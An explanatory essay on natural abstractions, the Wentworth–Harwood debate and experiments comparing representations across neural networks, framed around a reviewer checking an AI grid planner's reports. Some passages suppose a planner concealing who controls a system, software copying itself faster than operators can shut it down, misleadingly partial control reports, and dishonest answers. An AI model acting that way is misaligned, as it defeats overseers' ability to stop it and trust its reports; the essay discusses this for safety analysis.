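Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the definitions depend on which variables one starts from. Take two atoms of equal mass, bound together in a molecule that drifts around a room. If the variables are the atoms' positions *x*₁ and *x*₂, either one locates the molecule very precisely, so its location is approximately a redund. The atoms' centre of mass *c* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 and separation *s* = *x*₂ − *x*₁ together contain the same information as the two positions. But the separation doesn't help locate the molecule, and if *c* and *s* vary independently, they share no information, so the natural latent over them is empty.

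An agent who uses *c* and *s* still tracks the molecule's location, which is *c*. But *c* is now one of the parts, and the agent needs no latent to explain how *c* relates to *s*. Theorem 1 therefore gives no guarantee about the location.

Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Things interact with their neighbours, so the sensible parts are small patches of space and time. Variables that mix the states of five distant patches make no sense, and an agent's senses would not normally deliver data in that form. The way one describes the inside of a single patch does not matter, because it does not change what the patch has in common with the others.

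One of the critics remained sceptical. Describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it seems reasonable, although this mixes all of them together. Also, many changes of description, each confined to its own neighbourhood, can add up to a change that involves everything if the neighbourhoods overlap.

For the death count, the reviewer can choose the register and the survey as the parts. They are separate because different people compile them, and the planner's latents have to explain why they agree. Control over the grid's off switch has no such obvious division. The reviewer could divide the system by organisation, piece of equipment or software component, and a fact about control that is redundant under one division might not be redundant under another.

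### Information that nobody can use

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the results ignore how a system encodes its abstractions. Two latents can contain the same information even when one is easy to read and the other is practically impossible to read.

One-way permutations are an extreme case. They rearrange all the strings of a given length by a rule that is quick to apply but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. As a small illustration, dividing 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2¹⁰ by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Every number from 1 to 10 appears once, so each remainder identifies the power that produced it. One can find that power by looking down the list, but if 11 were replaced with a suitable prime number of many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method on an ordinary computer would find it in a reasonable time.

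If a planner's latent were the register after such a scrambling, the planner would still satisfy Theorem 1, because each scrambled string corresponds to only one register. The latent would determine the death count, so the tracking step would succeed in theory. The matching step would fail, because a researcher would have no feasible way to extract the count from the planner's internal activity. Unlike ordinary encryption, the scrambling might not have a key.

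Wentworth fully agreed with this objection. He said he had worked mainly on encoding over the previous month, and that his earlier results related one system's high-level summary to another's.

A planner that has to use its latents cannot scramble them this badly. If it can generate a plausible copy of next year's register from them, the reviewer can ask for one and count the deaths in it. When the latents determine the count, nearly every copy will give the same number. A planner with only the scrambled string would have to reverse the permutation before it could produce a copy. But this applies only to planners that can generate the records, and one that learned only to score plans might not be able to.

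### Information that no single part holds

When a staircase has a light switch at each end, no one can tell from the position of one switch whether the light is on, because that depends on whether the two positions are the same. Logicians call this kind of combination exclusive or (XOR), and it extends to any number of parts.

Suppose each of 100 substations has an independent, random setting of 0 or 1, and the operators can shut the grid down exactly when an even number of settings are 1. All 100 settings together determine whether the operators have control, but any 99 give no information about it, so this fact is not a redund over the substations. Because the settings are independent, an empty latent is a perfect mediator, and the planner's latents need not record whether the operators have control.

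Some versions of the theory use a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that one can recover a variable from all the parts but one. Wentworth's procedure of erasing a variable and restoring it from the rest tests for this weaker form. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that a condensation yields latents of the weaker kind for any group of observables. It yields latents that one can recover from each part alone only if smaller groupings of those observables share almost nothing extra.

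The weaker form has the opposite problem. If the 100 settings always include an even number of 1s, any 99 of them determine the last one. Every setting counts as redundant, so the "summary" is the complete list. But someone missing two settings can't work out either one, only whether they are equal.

Replying to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth suggests erasing and restoring small groups of variables together, which helps here. Erasing two settings at a time gradually randomises the list, so the individual settings no longer count as redundant. But some error-correcting codes can restore ten or a hundred missing entries at once, and no single group size works for all such codes.

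Natural processes seem unlikely to keep important facts in this form for long, because one accidental flip anywhere changes the answer. But people sometimes use it deliberately. Cryptographers split a secret key among several holders so that none can use it alone, and a planner could do something similar to conceal who controls a system.

### Long chains and practical distances

The telephone theorem describes what information survives as a chain of messages grows without limit, but people use abstractions at finite distances, as Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out. Suppose each link in a chain flips a bit with probability one in a thousand. In the limit, no information about the original bit survives, but 0.92 bits remain after 10 links, 0.56 after 100 and 0.013 after 1,000. Someone 10 links away should keep the bit in their model, while someone 1,000 links away can safely drop it. A planner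 and a reviewer who look ahead over different periods might likewise keep different variables without either making a mistake.

Wentworth accepted this objection too, and said the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts under review. Theorem 1 is a substantial improvement here because it applies to two finite observables and has an explicit error bound.

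The theorems do not show that there are few shared variables. Wentworth told the critics that intuitions from physics had led him to think deterministic constraints basically imply a small number of dimensions, but that this is arguably not true in general. In Alice's channel, the natural latent is a million bits long. Even if every latent in a planner's model were natural, there could still be far too many for the reviewer to read.

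### Rare disasters

The reviewer of the grid plan may care most about an event that will probably not happen, such as a winter blackout that kills thousands. Let *R* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A simple calculation shows how little uncertainty, in bits, such a variable has before anyone learns anything:

| Chance of the disaster | Entropy of *R* | 0.12 bits as a multiple of this |
|---|---|---|
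| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 bits | 81 |

In Carol's coin example, the general bound left at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. That is a strong guarantee for a common event, but if a disaster has a chance of 1 in 100 or less, a latent that contains no information about it satisfies the same bound.

Guessing accuracy hides the problem, because someone who always predicts no disaster is right 99 per cent of the time if the chance of one is 1 in 100, and 99.99 per cent of the time if it is 1 in 10,000. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" in a footnote as having a conditional entropy close to zero, and warns that this may not imply other senses of the phrase. A conditional entropy close to zero doesn't imply that the latents distinguish the winters with a disaster from the winters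 without one.

The theorem is useful for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance only if its errors add up to much less than 0.011 bits. Good records might keep the errors that small. A survey that misses one in ten disasters this rare and never raises a false alarm adds only about 0.0015 bits of error. The mediation error is harder to keep small, because the two records share details such as surnames.

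Reducing each record to one entry, disaster or no disaster, removes the surnames, but the reviewer can then apply the theorem only by assuming its conclusion. If both entries always equal *R*, the information they share beyond the latents is exactly the uncertainty about *R* that remains once the latents are known.

A more promising approach is to consider only the conditions under which the disaster is likely. If it happens in one out of three extremely cold winters, *R* has 0.92 bits of entropy within those winters, and a bound of 0.12 bits is informative again. But a small average error over all winters is no longer enough. Suppose such a winter comes once in a hundred years, and the planner's latents indicate when one occurs. A mediation error of 0.1 bits over all winters could then be as large as 10 bits in the extremely cold ones, if all of it falls there. The reviewer would need to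 test the planner's model on extremely cold winters.

### Planners without convenient mediators

All of these guarantees assume that the planner's latents are mediators. Wentworth and Lorell justify this assumption by saying that someone modeling how data arise would typically aim for mediators, but a predictor can succeed without being built that way.

*A summary of Condensation* illustrates the alternatives with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters arranged in two groups. One kind of model has a latent variable for each cluster's centre and each group's centre, much as a person would describe the picture. An autoregressive model instead predicts each point from all the points before it and has no separate variable for a cluster. A third kind passes a list of random numbers through a neural network that produces all 36 points at once. All three could describe the same data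 well.

The models without cluster variables still have mediators. In the third kind, the list of random numbers is a mediator because it fixes every point and so explains everything the points have in common. In an autoregressive model, the earlier points are the mediator. Large language models work this way, predicting each piece of text from the text before it. If such a planner reads the town's register and then predicts the survey, the register is a mediator between the two, so by Theorem 1 it determines the death count. But the reviewer had already assumed this by calling the count a redund. The network may or may not add up the deaths internally when it predicts the survey. That depends on how it learned the task, and researchers can find out only by examining the network.

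## Arguments over whether a more accurate model would keep human concepts

The theorems don't establish which concepts a planner would use, and researchers have mostly argued about that informally. If a planner far more accurate than people still uses something close to the human concept of death, the matching step is fairly easy, because a reviewer can convey the concept with a few examples. If the planner's ontology (the concepts it uses to represent the world) contains no similar concept, the reviewer has to write a definition that covers every case.

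### Four ways for systems to differ

Alfred Harwood, who helped find the flaw in the 2025 proof about random latents, rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural*. Harwood argues that when two systems use the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar, rather than because of the world they observe.

Two systems might form different concepts because they have different senses. One with a colour camera can form a concept of blue, while an otherwise identical one with a black-and-white camera cannot. They might live in different environments, like a programmer and a Sentinel Islander who has never come across a laptop. They might have different constraints. A tarantula could be present at lectures on Bulgarian history without forming a concept of Bulgaria. They might also have different goals. Honeybees respond to a dance that indicates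 flowers 40 metres away, but people needed years of study to understand it.

A defender of the hypothesis can dismiss each example by limiting the hypothesis to systems that are alike in that respect. Harwood objects that four such limits leave little of the original claim about "a wide variety of cognitive systems". The remaining claim is close to the trivial one that identical systems form identical abstractions.

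The planner of the grid reorganisation would share the reviewer's environment, but it might read every electricity meter in the country, hold far more in memory than any person and have goals its developers never intended. On Harwood's account, each of these differences is a reason to expect its concepts to differ from the reviewer's.

### Two goals on a six-by-six board

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game designed to isolate the effect of goals. The board has 36 pixels, each black or white. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

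Two different programs get a perfect score. One has a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. The other has one rule for the top half and one for the bottom half, so it is much shorter and uses an abstraction the first lacks. A training process that penalised long programs would favour the shorter one.

Harwood then imagines two systems that both have to be short and differ only in their goals. System A is scored as just described. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner four-by-four square. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to form "rim" and "middle", and expects neither to need the other's concepts. This is a thought experiment, but the expectation is reasonable.

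The game may not count against the hypothesis. If the starting colours are independent, no part of the board contains information about any other part, and the natural latent over the pixels is empty. The theory then gives no reason to expect any player to form either pair of concepts. One commenter similarly objected that all four concepts belong to the players' goals and not to the environment. The game shows that a system can get a concept from its goal alone, but not that changing the goal would make a system drop a concept that the environment supplies.

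The same commenter suggested putting both systems on one board. The two systems have the same target colour for 18 squares and opposite target colours for the other 18, which are the ten rim squares in the top half and the eight middle squares in the bottom half. A would then have to learn "rim" and "middle", because without B's concepts it could not easily predict which of its squares B will flip back.

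B's goal also leaves a natural latent in the world. Suppose an observer finds a finished board and knows that either A or B played alone. Any one of the 18 disputed squares shows which one played, and once the observer knows that, the other squares add no information. The player's identity is therefore both a redund and a mediator over those squares.

The two-player game gives a reviewer some reassurance. People's concepts influence what they do, so a planner that has to predict people has a reason to learn those concepts. However, A needs B's concepts only if B can affect A's score. If A moved a thousand times as fast as B, it could repaint each disputed square as soon as B changed it, without ever learning the pattern. Similarly, a planner that could achieve its goals whatever people did would have less need to understand them.

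### Cheap and correct reasoning

In the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth fully accepted only one of the four requirements, that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment. He argued that different senses only raise the level of capability at which systems converge. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

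Wentworth rejected the requirement that systems have similar goals and constraints, and said that a failure to converge across different ones is one of the main things that would falsify the hypothesis. In his view, a system's goals and constraints need only reward fairly general capabilities, which the system must then acquire. A fully general system must be able to use nearly all of a discrete set of natural abstractions, though it can learn them as needed. A weaker or more specialised agent uses only some of them, and two such agents share more of them if their senses and goals are similar.

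By this standard, neither the tarantula nor the pixel player is a counterexample, because neither has general capabilities. Harwood found this kind of response confusing, since people readily agreed that many systems fail to converge but did not count this as evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth's version can still be tested, because it predicts that systems should agree more as they become more capable. Harwood's account suggests that they should agree less if growing capability also makes their constraints and senses less alike. Comparisons of trained networks provide some evidence on this.

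Wentworth's argument for convergence is that reasoning both efficiently and correctly requires natural abstractions. He told Harwood that a system could model the world without them, for instance by simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, but that this might take exponentially large amounts of computation or data. A system could also save effort by using abstractions that don't fit the world, but its predictions would then be wrong. Wentworth agreed that the argument would apply even to an agent that cared only about the exact positions of particular atoms.

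A planner on ordinary hardware will not be able to predict deaths in a town by running a full quantum simulation. In general, describing the joint state of *n* particles that each have two possible states takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

But many levels of detail lie between a simulation of every particle and the concepts people use. An economist needs a figure for the wealth of a province because nobody can keep ten million households in mind. A planner could store a thousand numbers for each household in about 40 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone, and might never need the province's total for its own predictions. Limits on computation therefore rule out some alien ways of reasoning, but they do not establish that a planner would use abstractions at the same scale as people do.

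One commenter asked whether naturalness might come in degrees, with some abstractions requiring fewer resources than others. The strong form of the hypothesis would then be that the resources required rise in sharp steps. Wentworth preferred to say that a system can use some natural abstractions and not others, or can be wrong about some things. Alex Altair, whose conversation with Harwood helped inspire the post, suggested that a small change in goals might change a system's abstractions only slightly, while a large change in abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work that made it precise.

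### When better predictions need new concepts

There is an argument that a sufficiently accurate planner must go beyond human concepts. Let *C* be everything about the present that can be described in human concepts, and let *Y* be some future outcome. No forecast based on *C* alone can reduce the average uncertainty about *Y* below the conditional entropy H(*Y* | *C*). A planner that does better must distinguish between situations that have the same description in human concepts.

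Human concepts limit how accurately someone could predict even by using them perfectly, and people do not use them perfectly. A planner could therefore predict much better than any person just by combining familiar facts more skilfully. It needs new distinctions only once it has exhausted what the old ones can predict, and even then it may add them without discarding the old ones.

The history of astronomy includes examples of both outcomes. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 575 seconds of arc per century, or a sixth of a degree. Newton's theory of gravity explains all but 43 of these, and Einstein's general relativity explains the rest. General relativity replaces Newton's gravitational force with the curvature of space and time, which makes the force an approximation. But both theories predict Mercury's position in the sky, so astronomers could compare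 them using the positions they had recorded.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that even if general relativity is objectively the right way to think about gravity, an agent has no reason to adopt it if the agent never needs more accuracy than Newton's theory provides, or if its brain struggles with the mathematics. In Harwood's view, anyone who wants to show that capable systems will converge on an objective set of abstractions must also prove that those abstractions are the most useful ones.

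Theorem 1 supports the optimistic reading of the Mercury example for recorded quantities such as a town's death toll. If the theorem's conditions hold, the planner's latents determine the toll, no matter how many further distinctions they encode.

A harder problem arises when one word turns out to cover several things. Before mechanical ventilators, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity stopped within minutes of one another, so a doctor could infer the other two from any one. A ventilator can keep the heart beating for days after the brain has permanently stopped working, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide which of these mattered for calling someone dead. A planner with a detailed model of the body could have forecast precisely when the heart and brain would each stop, but that would not have settled which event people should call death.

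Few deaths in a blackout would raise this question, so it would hardly change the total for the grid plan. It would matter much more for a plan that introduced a new medical technology and left many people in a condition that the reviewer's definition was not written to cover.

### Choices in the physics of gases

Defenders of the hypothesis often illustrate it with a gas, whose later behaviour depends on little more than its pressure, volume and temperature. A critic might reply that these variables seem natural only because people care about large-scale behaviour. Someone who wanted to know where one particular molecule was would learn almost nothing from the pressure.

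But caring about the molecule does not make it predictable. If each collision doubles the error in a forecast, as in Wentworth's billiard example, an instrument a thousand times as precise extends the forecast by only ten collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so the gain lasts a few billionths of a second. After that, someone looking for the molecule can do no better than someone who knows the usual large-scale variables. The best summary of a gas depends on the observer's instruments and how far ahead they look, but even large differences between observers hardly change it.

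Critics can make a stronger case with entropy. A partition divides a box in half, with argon-36 on one side and the same number of atoms of a heavier isotope, argon-40, on the other, at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, an experimenter whose instruments cannot distinguish the isotopes will find that nothing has changed. An experimenter who can distinguish them will find that they mix and that the entropy rises by one bit per atom, because each atom could now be in either half. The second experimenter could even have obtained useful work from the mixing by using membranes that let only one isotope through.

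Both experimenters are right about the variables they chose, and the physics of the atoms doesn't determine which variables to choose. Physicists also need an extra assumption to explain why entropy was lower in the past, because the laws governing atoms work almost equally well in reverse. They usually assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. So even the standard example of a large-scale theory that follows from a small-scale one depends on choices and assumptions that don't come from the small-scale theory.

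This weakens the claim that nature alone picks out one set of concepts, but it causes little difficulty for the reviewer. The experimenter who can distinguish the isotopes can easily work out what the other experimenter will measure by ignoring the difference between the isotopes. The planner likewise has the more detailed description, and it only needs to work out the reviewer's variable from that description.

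A gas is also an unusually favourable case for the hypothesis because collisions quickly destroy the details, whereas details about people last much longer. A planner that knows which households depend on electric heating can use that information for years, so better data would improve its forecasts far more than better instruments would improve forecasts of a gas. This leaves more room for the planner and the reviewer to find different summaries useful.

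### Deaths, wealth and control

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth distinguishes trees, which are objects, from human values, which are properties of certain objects. He expects people to have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, but says his largest uncertainty is how to think about such properties. The reviewer's variables raise the same difficulty because none of them is an object. A death is an event in a person's life, wealth depends on what other people will accept, and control depends on what somebody could do.

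Death is the most favourable case for the view that a more accurate model would keep human concepts. When a person dies, they permanently stop eating, travelling, sending messages and using electricity. A planner that predicts any of these activities can save a great deal of work by representing death as the one change that ends them all. Doing so would help with any goal that requires predicting what people do.

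The number of deaths a plan causes is different from the number that occur under it. If 515 people in the town would die next year under the grid plan and 500 would die without it, the plan causes 15 more deaths. Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two years will happen. The planner can calculate the difference without any further concept, but it must forecast both years accurately.

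Wealth depends much more on people's conventions. Two fields can have identical soil and crops while one belongs to the farmer and the other to a bank. A system that modelled only the plants would not distinguish the fields, but one that had to predict who will harvest and sell the crops would need information about ownership, just as system A needed information about the rim and the middle. The two-player argument is therefore the main reason to expect a planner to share the human concept of wealth.

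A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not, since other cultures measured in cubits or yards. Similarly, the choice between pounds and dollars is arbitrary, but the concept of being able to obtain goods and services may not be. However, defining wealth involves more choices than picking a unit of measurement.

Suppose the plan's hourly electricity prices save a household with a battery £300 a year for ten years. Those savings are worth about £2,560 today if discounted at 3 per cent a year, and about £1,840 at 10 per cent. A statistician who counts only assets the household could sell would record no change in wealth. The planner and the reviewer could therefore agree on all the facts and still report different changes in wealth. The reviewer can resolve this by saying which definition to use, because a better understanding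 of the world would not reveal which one they meant.

The argument most relevant to control comes from another commenter, who thinks the hypothesis follows from what agents with long-term goals have in common. The commenter argues that a few levers in the environment determine much of its long-term condition, and that all such agents want to control them. An off switch for the grid's software is a plausible example. A planner with long-term goals would have good reason to model who can use the switch and what would happen if they did.

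However, the planner may understand control in terms of its own abilities. Suppose the operators need ten minutes to shut the software down, and the software can copy itself to other machines in one minute. A planner that reported only who has access to a working switch would be accurate, but would leave out that the operators can't stop the software.

Predictive accuracy also gives less assurance that a planner tracks control. If nobody ever presses the shutdown switch, software that would have obeyed it and software that would have ignored it can leave identical records, so a model could predict those records perfectly without representing the difference. Regular shutdown drills would provide some of the missing evidence, but only about how the software behaves in drills.

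### Variables that a planner can report without using

A planner can report a variable without reasoning in terms of it. Conventional weather models calculate temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for millions of small blocks of air. They have no variable for a cold front, but forecasters can find the fronts in the output. Forecasters sometimes disagree about where a front lies, because its definition leaves room for judgement, but they have much less trouble reading the temperature in a particular town.

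*Alignment By Default* describes an extreme version of this, a simulation of every molecule. A reviewer could count the entries in the simulated register, but to also count unregistered deaths, they would need a rule for recognising a dead person among the molecules.

The reviewer might prefer to teach the planner the concept with labelled examples. Wentworth discusses a similar approach for human values, in which a system first learns to predict the world and then learns from data about what people want. Ideally, the system would use a simple representation of human values that it already has, but it might instead learn how people produced the data. A planner taught about deaths this way might learn "cases that the labeller marks as a death", including the labeller's mistakes.

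According to *Alignment By Default*, the data would have to be good enough to point to the right concept but too poor for the system to work out how people collected it. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist. If the system has a simple representation of human values, he gives this route a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned system. The odds should be better for deaths, which are much easier to label than values. But greater accuracy is a disadvantage here, because a planner that models people very well can also model the people who label its examples.

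A shared ontology would therefore save the reviewer a lot of work, but it is not strictly necessary. If the planner shares the human concept of death, a few examples might be enough, and it would probably extend the concept to new cases much as people would. Otherwise the reviewer needs to write an explicit rule, and any gap in the rule becomes an error in the report. In either case, the planner also has to answer honestly, and it might not do so even if it can work out the variable.

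The reviewer needs translation in only one direction, from the planner's concepts to a short list of human ones. They can ask about deaths without understanding how the planner represents the chemistry of a transformer fire. But they learn nothing about dangers that affect none of the listed variables during the period they ask about. If the grid plan introduced a weakness that would cause no blackouts for 30 years, a truthful report on deaths over the next five would not include it. The planner might represent the weakness in terms that have no human equivalent, and the reviewer would not know to ask about it.

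## Experiments comparing what independently trained networks represent

Researchers can test part of the disagreement between Wentworth and Harwood by training neural networks separately and checking whether the more capable ones have more similar internal representations. Most experiments compare networks on photographs, captions and short texts, but a few compare models that predict the effects of actions or the behaviour of molecules.

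Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation. The list can be treated as a position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers cannot compare positions in two networks directly, because one network may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, in no common order. Instead, they give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network arranges them in its space. If one network takes images and the other takes text, the first receives photographs and the second receives their captions.

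### Neighbours and distances

Some measures use only which inputs are close together. For each input, a researcher lists the *k* inputs nearest to it in each network and calculates the share that appears on both lists. The average share is the nearest-neighbour overlap. It is 1 if the two lists match for every input and about *k*/(*n* − 1) if the two networks arrange the *n* inputs in unrelated ways.

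The other family uses the distances or similarities between all pairs of inputs. Its best-known member is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, the researcher makes a table *K* of the similarity between every pair of inputs and subtracts the row and column averages. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*₁, *K*₂⟩ / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖),

where the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries and the denominator rescales the result so that identical tables score 1.

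The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose two networks each represent six news reports by a single number:

| | Two hospital deaths | Two power cuts | Two bank failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| Network B | 0, 1 | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

Every report has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is a perfect 1. But the power cuts are twice as far from the deaths in network B as in network A. CKA compares the overall arrangement, and with one number per report it equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions, which is 0.25. That is hardly better than chance, since both measures would average 0.2 if network B's reports were shuffled at random.

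### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, summarise the reasons behind it. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, especially as they get larger. Each additional task also rules out some representations that were good enough for earlier tasks. This is close to Wentworth's argument that efficient and correct reasoning leaves a system little choice of abstractions.

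The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more of each item's ten nearest neighbours it shared with vision models. The overlap was small in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the same data, which means the two models shared on average between one and two neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

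Huh and colleagues also suggested that the networks might be converging on a measure of how much more often things occur together than chance would predict. For certain networks that learn which things occur together, the ideal similarity between *x* and *y* is log[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))] plus a constant. Two such networks that had learned the same frequencies would agree on every distance. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains the results, because the frequencies may differ between photographs and text, and because a few thousand numbers per input cannot reproduce a table of billions of frequencies unless the table has a simple structure, for which they know of no evidence.

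### Whether agreement grows with scale

Larger networks can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two such reasons. When representations have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated networks. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

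Gröger and colleagues correct the score by shuffling the captions, so that each image goes with a random caption, and recalculating it many times. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, an observed score *s* becomes (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

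Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend in CKA. Chance similarity varies between layers under CKA, and the threshold τ for the best match tends to follow the layers where chance similarity is highest, which need not be the layers that match best. If a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a larger model's is 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55, the corrected scores are 0.17 and 0.11, so the larger model now scores lower. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

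Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. In the table, 1 means that CKA with vision models always rises with the language model's size, and −1 means that it always falls:

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. Their evidence is limited, since they had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Even the more robust finding, that larger models share more neighbours, depends on details of the method. They found that normalising the data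 differently reversed the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison mixed up two questions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and measured the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. This measure is global but ignores exact distances. It grew with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

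You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 1 per cent difference in length reduced a link's weight to 37 per cent, the neighbour score fell to 5.8 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 5.5 per cent. A stricter test inevitably lowers the scores, but their growth with model size also flattened.

The tree measure may depend more on local structure than it appears to, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example of the six news reports, the networks arrange the topics differently, yet their trees share three of five links. All three shared links join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links between real vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs,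 but showed no clear trend with size.

Shi and colleagues tested whether 136 pairs of vision and language models agree on which pairs of inputs are further apart and differ only in how they stretch the scale, like two thermometers with differently spaced markings. Such a difference would be harmless, because a reviewer could convert one scale to the other. But allowing any stretch that kept the distances in order typically explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy than a simple change of units and starting point, so the networks do disagree about which inputs are more alike.

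### How fine the agreement is

With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images with captions. The overlap between the nearest neighbours in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one. In the larger collection, the nearest neighbour in the vision model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model might be a caption about the same make. Both are reasonable, but they do not match. More detailed captions and stronger language models did not close the gap.

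When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of a collection as neighbours (150,000 in a collection of 15 million), agreement between vision and language models held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the contents of each differently.

Shi and colleagues point out that comparing ten neighbours is a finer test in a larger collection, so some decline in overlap is expected. The size of the decline still depends on which networks are compared. When they enlarged a collection from 256 images to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell by about 90 per cent, from 0.091 to 0.0085. By the rates they report, the overlap fell by nearly 60 per cent for pairs of vision models and by about 4 per cent for copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. This pattern fits Harwood's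 view that systems share abstractions to the extent that they are alike.

The reviewer of the grid plan may not need networks to agree on fine distinctions, because deaths, wealth and control are coarse quantities. But the coarse categories in these experiments are kinds of pictures, such as cars or birds, while the number of deaths in a country is a total over many events. Two networks could both group reports of deaths together without either representing the total.

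Networks also agree less about things that rarely appear in their training data. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, on groups of 500 English words, from common to rare. The rarer the words, the less the models agreed. The decline was roughly proportional to 1/√*f*, where *f* is the word's frequency, just as the error of an average is proportional to 1/√*n* for a sample of size *n*. Under this rule, the part of the disagreement due to scarce data is ten times as large for a word that is a hundred times rarer. Agreement may also be weaker for plans that nobody has tried.

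Bangachev and colleagues also found some support for the claim that learners share a stock of roughly discrete items. They trained small networks called sparse autoencoders to rewrite each representation as a combination of 32 to 128 items from a list of 16,384. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the rewritten representations than between the originals, especially when one model used images and the other text. The items in different models' lists also matched far better than chance. However, the method forces every representation into this form, and sparse autoencoders don't always find the same items in the same network.

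### High similarity without shared knowledge

An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so it makes a useful control. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between pairs of trained models and 0.864 between pairs of untrained models of the same designs.

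These scores are not corrected for chance, but the number of dimensions cannot explain the whole result, because nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern and its chance level here is below 0.01. The overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. The similarity between untrained models can come only from the problems and the networks' common design. Untrained networks might place problems close together because the problems contain the same words. Trained networks could still share knowledge that untrained ones lack, but a high similarity score alone is no evidence that they do.

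The models were also more alike on problems they got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. CKA between two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters showed a similar gap. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, while science and common sense allow several good approaches. A reviewer cannot treat agreement between two models as a sign that both are right, since they may be making the same error.

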